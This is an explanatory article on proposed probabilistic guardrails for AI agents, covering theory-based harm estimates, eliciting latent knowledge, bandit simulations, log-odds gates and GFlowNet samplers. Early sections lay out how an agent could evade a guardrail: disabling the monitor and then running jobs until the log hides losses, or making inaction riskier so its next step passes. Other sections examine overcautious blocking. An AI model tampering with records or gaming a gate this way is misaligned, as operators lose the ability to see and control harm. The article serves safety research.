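When H comes from an incident log, H = 1 could mean either that harm has occurred or that the log records harm. Two theories that differ only in which meaning they use give every observation the same probability as long as the log is accurate.

Bengio and colleagues use this pair to analyse tampering. If the occurrence theory has a prior of 0.1 and the recording theory a prior of 0.2, their posterior ratio starts at 1 to 2 and is still 1 to 2 after a thousand accurate entries. Even perfectly accurate records therefore don't favour the theory that is right about harm.

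Now suppose the agent switches off the monitor that feeds the log and deletes the live storage, and the log shows no loss. This entry might have a probability of 0.999 under the recording theory and 0.001 under the occurrence theory. The ratio of the occurrence theory's probability to the recording theory's then drops from 1:2 to about 1:2,000. The false entry counts as strong evidence for the recording theory, which is right about the log but wrong about the harm. From the first logging failure on, the data no longer come from the occurrence theory, so the proof that the true theory stays in the plausible set no longer applies to it.

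Before that failure, a small enough α keeps both theories in the set. With the occurrence theory's prior of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, α again has to be below 0.005. The recording theory stays in too because its posterior is always twice as large. Suppose α is 0.004 and the agent proposes to switch off the monitor and delete the storage in one command. The harm probability is 0.95 under the occurrence theory and perhaps 0.001 under the recording theory, because the log would show no harm. The guardrail uses 0.95 and blocks the command. If such a command were allowed to run, the occurrence theory's weight would fall to about 0.0005 and the theory would leave the set. The guardrail could then allow any harm that the log wouldn't show.

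An agent could get around this by splitting the command in two. Switching off the monitor destroys no data, so its harm probability may be close to zero under both theories, and the guardrail allows it. The agent then runs routine jobs, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing some data. With the monitor off, the log shows no losses, as the recording theory predicts, and each clean entry cuts the odds of the occurrence theory by about 1 per cent. After about 480 jobs, the occurrence theory drops out of the set, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

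Bengio and colleagues therefore add the condition that the true theory must treat tampering with the records as a harm in itself. Switching off the monitor then has a high probability of harm under the occurrence theory, and the guardrail blocks it as long as that theory remains in the set. They conclude only that an AI system "could attempt to avoid" the first act of tampering. The condition is hard to meet because the specification has to cover ways of tampering that nobody has listed. A log can also fail without any action by the agent, for instance when a disk fills up, and blocking actions doesn't prevent that.

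Tampering is also possible when a program calculates harm from the predicted state. P_harm might track the harm-related part of the state correctly except when some other part is in an unusual, hard-to-reach configuration, such as one where the sensors return blanks. An agent that reached that configuration could cause harm that counts as zero.

A better theory would treat the harm and the log entry as separate variables. The entry would usually follow the harm, but may not if someone has disabled the monitor. This theory could predict false entries as accurately as the recording theory does, so tampering wouldn't reduce its weight relative to that theory. With a large enough prior, it would probably stay in the plausible set and keep predicting the harm that the log omits.

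### Rules in ordinary language

Operators normally state what they want to prevent in words. Bengio and colleagues note that labelling enough examples by hand to turn those words into a variable would be impractical. They refer instead to a proposal in Bengio's February 2024 post, in which a system learns to translate natural-language statements into formal variables and keeps a probability distribution over the possible translations.

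The rule "Do not delete customer data" is ambiguous when an agent proposes to remove an old duplicate of the customer table from the test environment. The rule could forbid only the loss of information, which would allow the removal because the original table is intact, or it could forbid deleting any copy.

| Reading | Posterior | Probability of violating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: no information may be lost | 0.97 | 0.002 |
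| Broad: no copy may be deleted | 0.03 | 1 |

The posterior average is about 0.032, so a threshold of 0.05 would allow the deletion. If each reading belongs to a separate theory, the plausible-set rule with α = 0.01 keeps the broad reading, returns a harm estimate of 1 and blocks the deletion. The agent could then ask the operator which reading is correct.

This works only if each reading belongs to a separate theory. If the designers put both readings into a single P_harm, every theory would give a harm probability of about 0.032, and the gate would allow the deletion even under the most cautious theory. The 0.5 for an hour's data loss in the PocketOS table has this flaw if it represents doubt about the rule. A cautious gate needs one theory in which an hour's loss is harm and another in which it isn't.

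Evidence about how people apply a rule can eliminate some readings of it. Suppose the operator approves the deletion of a similar duplicate, and this approval has a probability of 0.95 under the narrow reading and 0.05 under the broad one. The weight of the broad reading falls to about 0.0016, so that reading leaves the plausible set and the harm estimate drops to 0.002. But people often approve things without looking closely. In the Anthropic test described earlier, paid testers let through about 86 per cent of planted dangerous commands. If the operator is equally careless, the approval has a probability of about 0.86 even under the broad reading, whose weight then falls only to 0.027. The guardrail would keep blocking the deletion, which is right because the evidence is so weak.

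The list of possible readings must also include the intended one. LawZero's July 2026 paper defines a related requirement, *semantic coverage*, under which a predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data warrant it. The gate in that paper uses a single averaged probability, so a minority reading affects the decision only in proportion to its weight.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

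So far the oracle has been an explicit list of theories, each with a known meaning. A practical oracle would probably be a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether what it calls "harm" is harm itself or a record of harm. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed the general problem of ensuring that a model's answers reflect what the model internally represents as true, and named it *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

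Suppose people train a network to answer "Has customer data been lost?" and grade its answers against the log. The network could learn to report whether the data are gone or to predict what a person reading the log would conclude. Answers from both strategies are graded correct when the log is right, but the strategies give different answers when the log is wrong, which is when the guardrail most needs a true answer. A network that learned the second strategy could represent the loss internally and still give it a low probability.

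MacDermott accepted that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and said the harm estimates would require advances such as solving ELK (eliciting latent knowledge). He thought Bengio would probably agree.

### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn from text in which true statements, mistakes and lies all look alike. In LawZero's July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose to start by rewriting every item before training, a process they call *epistemic contextualization*. Each item becomes a record of either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that was actually run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, place and date. Most text is recorded as a communication act by default.

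One example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose website explains gravity by saying that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training record would state that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and whose probability the system has to infer. The system would presumably give it a very low probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

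The same treatment could apply to a backup service that displays the message "backup completed". Suppose backups succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the message appears after 99 per cent of successes but also after 60 per cent of failures. Given the message, the probability that the backup exists is about 0.94. An engineer then tries to restore the backup and fails. A failed restore has a probability of 0.02 if the backup exists and 0.9 if it doesn't, so the probability that it exists falls to about 0.25. The failed restore changes this estimate but not the record that the message appeared. If a guardrail treated the message as proof that the backup exists, the failed restore would not change its assessment of the deletion.

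The design adds a component called the Explainer to help the predictor learn about such facts. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. When a record contains a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor gives each statement a probability and uses these probabilities to make its predictions, so training improves the probabilities even though nobody observes the facts directly. A user can then ask whether data will be lost, instead of what an engineer would report.

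Bengio and colleagues expect "X is true" to have its ordinary meaning because that meaning explains the most data. For example, the disappearance of a database would explain customers' complaints, failed bookings and engineers' emails. A variable that actually meant "the log records a loss" would explain the log but not the complaints. They argue that a hidden meaning makes the explanation of the data longer, which training penalises. They add that the Explainer has to state its reasoning in words, so people can inspect it, and that an argument is also penalised if its steps don't support its conclusion.

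This is a reasonable answer where the training data contain many cases in which the records did not match the facts, such as fraud, broken sensors and mistaken reports. It is weaker for tampering that falsifies every source at once. If no complaint, measurement or later discovery ever contradicted the records, the two meanings would fit the data equally well, and only the prior could make one more probable than the other. A future agent might be capable of deceptions unlike any in the data.

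Contextualization also offers some protection against false text that an agent writes itself. If the agent adds "backup verified" to a file, the record shows only that the agent wrote those words, and the claim being true is just one possible explanation for why it did. Bengio and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out attacks that alter much of the training data or corrupt the program that sorts claims from facts.

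They concede that ELK "is not fully resolved". The network might encode beliefs that no sentence in its language expresses, and the Explainer couldn't reveal those. They argue that their safety theorem doesn't require a complete solution. Their argument concerns how the predictor is trained.

Much of the rest is still a plan. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it. It also assumes that factual variables will dominate the explanations and keep their intended meaning in fields with few direct observations, an assumption that needs testing. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing answers to closely matched questions, such as whether a claim is true and whether someone has asserted it, and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

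Contested values pose a further problem. The system can record that someone called an action unfair, but the paper doesn't guarantee that it would converge on the moral truth, and limits its accuracy claims to statements that are either true or false. Someone would therefore have to translate a rule such as "Treat customers fairly" into events that either happen or don't. The paper leaves the choice of H to people and calls it a very difficult normative question. It says that finding an H that could withstand a capable system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that H needn't be perfect, because in the proposed design H affects only the gate and the safety analysis. An operator still has to choose H with care, since the gate won't block a danger that H leaves out.

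## How many safe actions the guardrail blocks

A guardrail that blocks every action satisfies all the bounds on harm, because the bounds limit only how far an estimate can fall below the true probability, not how far it can rise above it. To see the downside of caution, Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails in a small simulation they call an exploding bandit. A *bandit* is a standard test problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward.

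### The exploding bandit

Each episode has ten arms and lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent can see each arm's features, which are drawn at random from ten possible ones. A list of ten zeros and ones, hidden from the agent, gives the value of each feature. An arm's mean reward is the sum of its features' values, and every pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all of them start with the same prior weight.

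The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues set the limit to the mean reward that the best of the ten arms has on average, which works out at about 4.1. An arm's probability of exploding on a given pull then depends on its mean reward:

| Mean reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

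The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. The agent ignores the danger and favours arms with a high expected reward. If it expects one arm's reward to be 2 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as likely to pull that arm.

Before each pull, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated harm probability exceeds C, and the agent picks from the rest. If no arms are left, the episode ends. Three of the guardrails use the product rule, the plausible-set rule and the posterior average. The fourth cheats by using the harm probability under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues averaged explosions and rewards over 10,000 episodes for different values of C:

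| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory known | Near zero for small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average at larger C |
| Posterior average | None for small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory at larger C |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks an arm | Rises with the extra risk, but starts to fall at C = 0.1 as early explosions cut episodes short |
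| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the posterior average, lower where explosions are more frequent |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because it blocks almost every arm |
| Product rule | Few | Low |

The first pull shows where these differences come from. With no data yet, a guardrail's estimate for an arm depends only on the arm's number of features. An arm with five features could have any mean reward from 0 to 5. If α is 1/1,024 or less, the plausible set contains every theory, including one in which all five features are worth 1, so the estimate is 0.81. The posterior average for the same arm is 0.14.

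The next table gives the consequences at C = 0.1, calculated from the rules of the game. An arm counts as safe if its true harm probability is at most 0.1, that is, if its mean reward is 2 or less. About 53 per cent of arms are safe.

| Guardrail at the first pull | Safe arms blocked | Dangerous arms admitted | Episodes with at least one arm admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True theory known | 0% | 0% | 97% |
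| Plausible set, α = 1, ties broken at random | 36% | 40% | 97% |
| Posterior average | 43% | 17% | 99% |
| Plausible set, α ≤ 1/1,024 | 90% | 0% | 43% |

The most cautious guardrail allows no dangerous arms, but it blocks nine in ten safe arms and ends 57 per cent of episodes before the agent has pulled any arm. At C = 0.01, it ends about 90 per cent of episodes before the first pull. The product rule gives the same results at this point because all theories have equal weight, so the theory that predicts the most harm has the largest product.

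Evidence accumulates slowly compared with the length of an episode. If a theory is wrong by 1 about an arm's mean reward, each pull of that arm raises the log odds against the theory by 0.5 on average. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 14 of the episode's 25 pulls, and those pulls provide no evidence about features the arm lacks.

### How often the estimate is high enough

In a second test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no explosions. They recorded how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem behind the rule guarantees that the estimate is this high with a probability of at least 1 − α ÷ P(truth), which here is 1 − 1,024α. This bound is 95 per cent for α = 0.00005 and 49 per cent for α = 0.0005. It is below zero at α = 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing for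 almost the whole range of α.

For larger α, the estimates were at least as high as the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. When Bengio and colleagues examined only actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates for large α were usually too low.

Guesses made before seeing any data show the same pattern. Suppose we guess the value of an arm with five features by picking one of the 1,024 theories at random. If only one of the features is worth anything, the guess is at least as high as the truth 97 per cent of the time, because almost every theory values the arm at 1 or more. That falls to 19 per cent if four of the features are worth something. An operator who tests a guardrail should therefore measure its errors on dangerous actions separately, because a large number of harmless actions can hide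 them in the overall error rate.

The simulation is also an easy case for the method. The true theory is always on the list, its prior is known, and a computer can handle all 1,024 theories exactly. Harm is a high reward, which the agent observes, so a theory that is wrong about an arm's danger also mispredicts its reward. Theories that predict the same rewards for all ten arms therefore agree about the danger too, and the simulation leaves out the hardest case, in which theories agree about everything observed but disagree about harm. The agent also never searches for errors in the estimate. A realistic list might contain many more theories that predict harm, so the share of arms blocked here doesn't indicate how many safe actions a real guardrail would block.

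### Risk over a whole task

Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions at C = 0.1, because small risks accumulate over repeated actions. Bengio and colleagues note that if each action has a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. No arm in the simulation has a risk of exactly 0.1. The most dangerous arm that this guardrail allows has a risk of 0.017 per pull, and 25 pulls of it lead to an explosion about 35 per cent of the time.

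To keep the total risk over n actions below some limit, an operator can set the threshold for each action to the limit divided by n. A limit of 1 per cent requires a threshold of 0.0004 for 25 actions and 0.00001 for 1,000. The actions needn't be independent, because the probability that at least one does harm can't exceed the sum of each action's probability of harm given what happened before it.

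The guarantee itself may also fail, with probability δ, so the limit on the total risk is

n × C + δ

With δ = 0.05, no threshold can guarantee a total of 1 per cent. The operator could split the limit evenly and choose δ = 0.005 and C = 0.0002. In the simulation, α would then have to be below 0.000005.

Thresholds this low block many safe actions. At C = 0.0004, even a guardrail given the true theory would admit only arms with a mean reward of zero. A plausible-set guardrail with α below 1/1,024 would at first admit only arms with no features, and only 1 per cent of episodes contain such an arm.

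When risks are uneven, a total risk budget blocks fewer acceptable actions than a fixed threshold for each action. Suppose 24 of 25 actions have a harm estimate of 0.00001 and the last has an estimate of 0.009. The sum is 0.00924, which is within a budget of 0.01, but a fixed threshold of 0.0004 would block the last action. Overestimating harm uses up the budget too quickly. If the cautious estimates are ten times too high, the agent has to stop after taking a tenth of the risk the operator was willing to accept.

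### Why overcaution persists

The guardrail may remain overcautious even with more data. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. If the guardrail blocks an action because of such a theory, nobody sees the result that would refute it, so the theory stays plausible and the guardrail keeps blocking the action.

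Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.02 assigns a 0.9 probability that deleting any storage block will corrupt the provider's index. All other theories put the probability of harm at 0.001. With α = 0.004, the first theory is in the plausible set, so the guardrail blocks every deletion. As in the PocketOS illustration, reading and writing files provides no evidence for one theory over another. But if an engineer deletes one block without damage, the first theory's weight falls to about 0.002 and it leaves the plausible set. The guardrail can then allow similar deletions.

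The product rule also has a problem with completely safe actions. If the true probability of harm is zero, the true theory's product is zero, so any theory that predicts some harm has a larger product, no matter how little weight it has. The guardrail may therefore keep blocking the action even when the oracle gives the true theory almost all the weight.

As the engineer's deletion suggests, one remedy is to have someone trustworthy demonstrate actions that the agent may not yet take. Bengio and colleagues mention such a mentor as a plausible approach and cite earlier theoretical work.

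### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that combines worst-case planning with a mentor, which can be either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent's caution is part of how it chooses actions, so it has no separate gate.

The agent ranks its theories by posterior weight and keeps them in order, starting with the highest, until the kept theories hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. If the weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it keeps two theories at β = 0.9 and all three at β = 0.96. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any kept theory predicts, then chooses the plan with the highest score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

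At each step, the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act instead. It samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor from their posteriors, then calculates the value of acting as that mentor would in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor. For example, if its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.4 and the mentor's calculated value is 0.7, the agent defers when the random amount is below 0.3. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

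If the agent's lists include the true theories of the world and of the mentor, then with probability one, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

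The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ [ c × P(τ*) ]

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor causes it, or it doesn't happen. Here c is the prior of a certain twin of the true theory, divided by the prior of the true theory itself. The twin makes the same predictions as the true theory until E happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever.

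Until E happens, the twin keeps the same weight relative to the true theory, so it is as unlikely as the true theory to fall far below its prior. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the theories the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Untested twins allowed a system to misbehave in Cohen and colleagues' later work on imitation, but they keep this agent safe because it acts on the worst theory rather than the average.

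The theorem requires only that a program could detect E within the time and memory limits that define the agent's list of theories. Nobody has to describe E in advance, or even recognise it when it happens. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and the twin's program is ten bits longer, c is about 0.001. A 95 per cent guarantee then requires a β of at least 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest easing this requirement by having the mentor take every action for a long initial period.

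The theorem also applies to every useful action that nobody has tried before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent that has never sent an invoice treats the first one like a catastrophe and leaves it to the mentor. One demonstration removes this particular reason for caution, because the twin predicted zero reward and the real reward is always above zero. But if the mentor accidentally causes a disaster, that removes the protection against repeating it for the same reason.

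Cohen and Hutter acknowledge other limitations. Their agent can't be computed unless its list of theories is very simple. Their results on reward and on deferring hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how many requests the mentor must answer or how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The results also concern reward, so they don't limit how many safe actions a separate harm gate would block. They do suggest how such a gate could learn. It would refer blocked actions to a person, and the outcomes of what that person did would reduce the weight of theories that overestimate harm, but actions the person never takes would stay blocked.

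### When blocking does harm

A fixed threshold doesn't account for the harm that could result if the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server and has already shut down the old one. The probability of harm is 0.10 if it finishes the job and 0.30 if it stops halfway. With a threshold of C = 0.05, the guardrail blocks the next step, which triples the probability of harm.

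The gate that Bengio and colleagues propose in LawZero's July 2026 paper compares the two options. It was designed for a predictor that either releases an answer or abstains, and it works with log-odds:

logit p = log [ p ÷ (1 − p) ]

increase = max { 0, logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain) }

The gate withholds the answer if the increase is at least as large as a limit the operator has set, here called the *log-odds margin*. For an agent, releasing an answer corresponds to taking the proposed action, and withholding it corresponds to falling back on some conservative default.

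A margin of 0.7 allows an action to roughly double the odds of harm. The table compares it with a fixed threshold of 0.05, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Harm probability if blocked | Harm probability if admitted | Increase in log-odds | Margin of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | admit | block |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | block | admit |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | admit | block |

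The first row is the server move, which the margin allows because it makes harm less likely. The action in the second row adds 0.002 to the probability of harm, but the margin blocks it because it triples the odds. The action in the third row adds 0.05, which is 25 times as much, but the margin allows it because the odds were already high and rise by a smaller factor. The margin is therefore strict when the background risk is low and lenient when it is high. An operator who cares about the absolute increase in risk would need a second limit.

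The rule could block actions with negligible risk when probabilities are very small, because a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3. Bengio and colleagues move probabilities away from 0 and 1 before taking logarithms, mainly to avoid infinite values. If the minimum is 0.0001, both probabilities become 0.0001 and the increase is zero. If a harm is so severe that a one-in-100,000 chance is too high, the operator would have to set a much lower minimum.

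If an overcautious theory predicts disaster whatever the agent does, releasing an action is exactly as bad as abstaining under that theory, so the comparison gives no reason to block anything. A theory that predicts disaster from acting but not from abstaining still gives a reason to block.

But because the gate averages over theories, a theory that predicts harm whether or not the agent acts can hide the risk that the action adds. For example, adding a theory with a weight of 0.02 and a 0.9 probability of harm either way to the second row of the table raises the averages to about 0.019 for abstaining and 0.021 for acting. The increase in log-odds drops from 1.10 to 0.10, so the gate admits an action it would otherwise have blocked. A more cautious gate could calculate the increase under each plausible theory and use the largest, which would still be 1.10.

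The choice of default also matters. In the server example, shutting down the old server made stopping dangerous. An agent that can make inaction riskier can make its next action look harmless by comparison. The gate therefore has to block the earlier step, which it can do only if its harm estimate for that step includes what may happen later.

Small increases can also add up, because each comparison starts from the situation that earlier releases have produced. If ten releases in a row each raise the log-odds by 0.69, just under the margin, the probability of harm goes from 0.001 to about 0.5. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the increase over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. Releases can all stay within the margin and still exceed this limit together, so someone has to check or assume for each use that the limit holds. The researchers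 suggest dividing the total allowed increase among the releases, either in fixed shares or from a running budget, once someone has established how the individual increases combine. If the increases simply add up, a total of 0.7 over ten releases leaves a margin of 0.07 for each, which allows a release to raise the odds of harm by about 7 per cent.

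## Computing the estimate for realistic theories

The examples so far had two or three theories and the exploding bandit had 1,024, so a computer could check them one by one. With realistic theories, an oracle has three computing problems. It has to compute the theories' posteriors. For each proposed action, it has to search the plausible theories for the one that predicts the most harm. It also has to hold a theory in memory and run it, which may be impossible for a theory that describes all of a company's systems, customers and suppliers.

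The number of theories grows exponentially with their detail. If a theory is a list of d yes-or-no features, there are 2^d theories:

| Features (d) | Theories | Time to check them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | a second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

The number of possible causal graphs, which connect variables with arrows from cause to effect and contain no loops, grows even faster. There are 25 such graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about 4 × 10^18 for ten.

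### Why rare theories are hard to find

Multiplying one theory's prior by its likelihood is often manageable, but turning these products into posteriors requires a sum over all theories, which is hard to compute. A program can avoid this sum if it can draw theories at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior. The average of the drawn theories' harm probabilities then approximates the posterior average. In the log-file example, 1,000 draws would estimate the average of 0.0357 with a standard error of about 0.004. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of theories, so it would be the same for 10^30 theories if their harm probabilities were spread in the same way.

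The plausible-set rule uses the highest harm probability in the set, and sampling is much worse at finding that than at estimating the average. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.001 and gives an action a harm probability of 0.9, while all other theories give it 0.001. The probability that 1,000 draws all miss the first theory is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Missing it only lowers the estimated average from 0.0019 to 0.001. But with α = 0.0005 the theory belongs to the plausible set, so the rule's estimate should be 0.9. If the draws miss the theory, the estimate is 0.001 and the guardrail allows the action.

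Reducing the probability of a miss to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 draws. In general, a 95 per cent chance of finding a theory whose posterior is α takes about 3 ÷ α draws. The bandit requires an α of 0.00005, which takes 60,000 draws, and the α that a 100-bit program requires takes 7.5 × 10^31.

An incomplete search can make the estimate too low but never too high, because the highest harm probability among the plausible theories found can't exceed the highest in the whole set. If the oracle draws new theories for every check and an agent proposes the same action ten times, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one check misses the dangerous theory. If the oracle reuses its draws, repeating the proposal doesn't help the agent, but any theory those draws missed will be missing from the checks on every action.

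The oracle must also decide whether each theory it finds is plausible, which depends on the combined weight of all the theories ranked above it. A simpler test is to keep every theory with a posterior of at least α. This preserves the guarantee, because the true theory's posterior stays above α whenever the floor in Proposition 4.2 holds. But the oracle still needs the posterior to apply this test, so it must estimate the sum that normalizes it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior.

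### Building theories piece by piece

For the weighing problem, they favour amortised inference, in which a neural network does most of the computation during training so that it can produce samples quickly at run time. One such method, the *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), builds an object one piece at a time. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to a chosen score. If the objects are theories and the score is prior × likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

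Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, applied the method to causal graphs. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the only open questions are whether bookings depend on a storage block and whether a monthly report does. Each dependence is an arrow, so there are four possible graphs:

| Arrows | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
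|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Storage → bookings | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Storage → report | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The network starts from a graph with no arrows. Once trained, it stops there with probability 0.4, adds the bookings arrow with probability 0.4, or adds the report arrow with probability 0.2. After the bookings arrow, it stops with probability 0.75 and otherwise adds the report arrow. After the report arrow, it stops with probability 0.5 and otherwise adds the bookings arrow. It can reach the graph with both arrows by two routes, so it produces that graph with probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the graph's posterior probability. A graph with ten arrows has more than 3.6 million routes, one for each order of adding the arrows.

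To learn these probabilities, the network compares pairs of graphs that differ by one arrow. For every step from a graph G to a larger graph G′, training tries to satisfy the condition

R(G′) × B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

Here R is prior × likelihood, P is the network's probability for a step, and B is a fixed probability of going back from G′ to G, for example by removing a random arrow. For the step that adds the bookings arrow first, the left side is 0.003 × 1 × 0.4 and the right side is 0.004 × 0.4 × 0.75, which both equal 0.0012. An untrained network that gave every option an equal chance would have 0.001 on the left and 0.00067 on the right, and training would reduce the squared logarithm of their ratio. The condition doesn't include the sum over all graphs, and if it holds for every step, the network samples exactly from the posterior.

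An older approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts from one graph and moves to others by adding or removing arrows. MCMC can take a long time to move between groups of plausible graphs, whereas a GFlowNet builds every sample from scratch. Deleu and colleagues report that their GFlowNet compared favourably with MCMC and other methods on simulated and real data, and approximated the exact posterior accurately on smaller graphs. Their GFlowNet can learn from both interventions and passive observation.

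The 2022 method needs a formula for the probability of the data given a graph alone, and such formulas exist only for limited kinds of model. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction. Its network first builds the graph and then samples the parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly each cause affects its effects. These relationships can be as complicated as a neural network can represent. A harm estimate needs the parameters because an arrow from storage to bookings doesn't determine how likely a deletion is to lose data.

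These results support using GFlowNets to estimate the posterior average more strongly than they support using them to find a cautious theory. A network that never produced a theory with a posterior of 0.001 could still match the rest of the posterior almost perfectly.

### Reasoning chains and newer samplers

Many theories about an agent's environment are easier to express in words than as graphs. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied GFlowNet training to a language model with 6 billion parameters in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as an unobserved variable. The model learned to sample different chains of reasoning in proportion to their posterior probability. It then combined the answers the chains led to.

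With ten labelled examples, this method was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. On integer arithmetic with 50 worked demonstrations, it outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by 63 per cent. Scores on these tasks depend on the quality of the combined answer and don't show whether the model ever samples an unlikely chain that would reveal a danger.

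In a common scheme for exploring during training, a GFlowNet mostly follows its current probabilities and sometimes takes a random step. A later paper, *Avoid What You Know* (2026), illustrates how a network trained this way can keep sampling a region it already fits well while misrepresenting other regions of high probability. If training can neglect probable theories, the operator of a guardrail has little reason to expect it to cover a theory with a posterior probability of 0.001.

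Another line of work connects GFlowNets to reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner with prior × likelihood as its reward would always build the empty graph in the example above, because that graph scores highest. This amounts to the best-guess rule. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) describes how a bonus for varied choices changes the result. With the right weight on the bonus, the best policy builds each object with probability proportional to its reward, so developers can use reinforcement learning algorithms to train samplers.

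Training still takes many samples. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists attempts to reduce the number, including better training objectives, better exploration and shorter construction sequences. It also surveys applications, including molecules, evolutionary trees and language models. A guardrail that misses an unusual theory may allow a disaster, which is worse than the lost discovery that would result from missing an unusual object in most of these applications.

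### Searching for the cautious theory

The cautious theory depends on the action, so the search has to be repeated for every proposed action. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling theories at a low temperature, which makes the sampler favour high scores more strongly. At temperature T, the sampler raises each theory's score to the power 1 ÷ T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of one half, for example, squares the scores before rescaling.

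The choice of score matters. The next table uses the three theories from the log-file example, where the billing theory is the dangerous one:

| Theory | Posterior, T = 1 | Posterior, T = ½ | Posterior × harm, T = 1 | Posterior × harm, T = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 70% | 88% | 2% | 0.05% |
| A monthly report reads them | 25% | 11% | 14% | 3% |
| The billing system reads them | 5% | 0.5% | 84% | 97% |

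Lowering the temperature of the posterior alone makes the dangerous theory harder to find. Scoring theories by posterior × harm probability makes it the most common sample, and lowering the temperature then makes it more common still, as the product rule requires. In the earlier example, where the dangerous theory has a posterior of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.9, this score would select it in 47 per cent of draws, so ten draws would miss it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. For the plausible-set rule, the score could be the harm probability for theories whose posterior is at least α and zero for the rest.

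These figures assume a sampler that draws in proportion to the score, and building one is the hard part. At a low temperature, a sampler can get stuck on the first dangerous theory it finds and miss a worse one. Annealing reduces this risk by starting at a high temperature, where the sampler explores widely, and gradually lowering it. Engineers have long used it to search for the best of many good solutions.

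*Sequential Monte Carlo*, another candidate, builds many theories in parallel, for instance 1,000, adding one piece at a time. After each addition, it scores the partial theories, copies the promising ones and drops the others. A guardrail could direct the search towards plausible theories that predict harm. But a theory may not predict harm until its last piece is added, and the search may have dropped all such theories by then. For example, "the live database uses this storage" may look unremarkable until it is followed by "and the only backup is in the same block".

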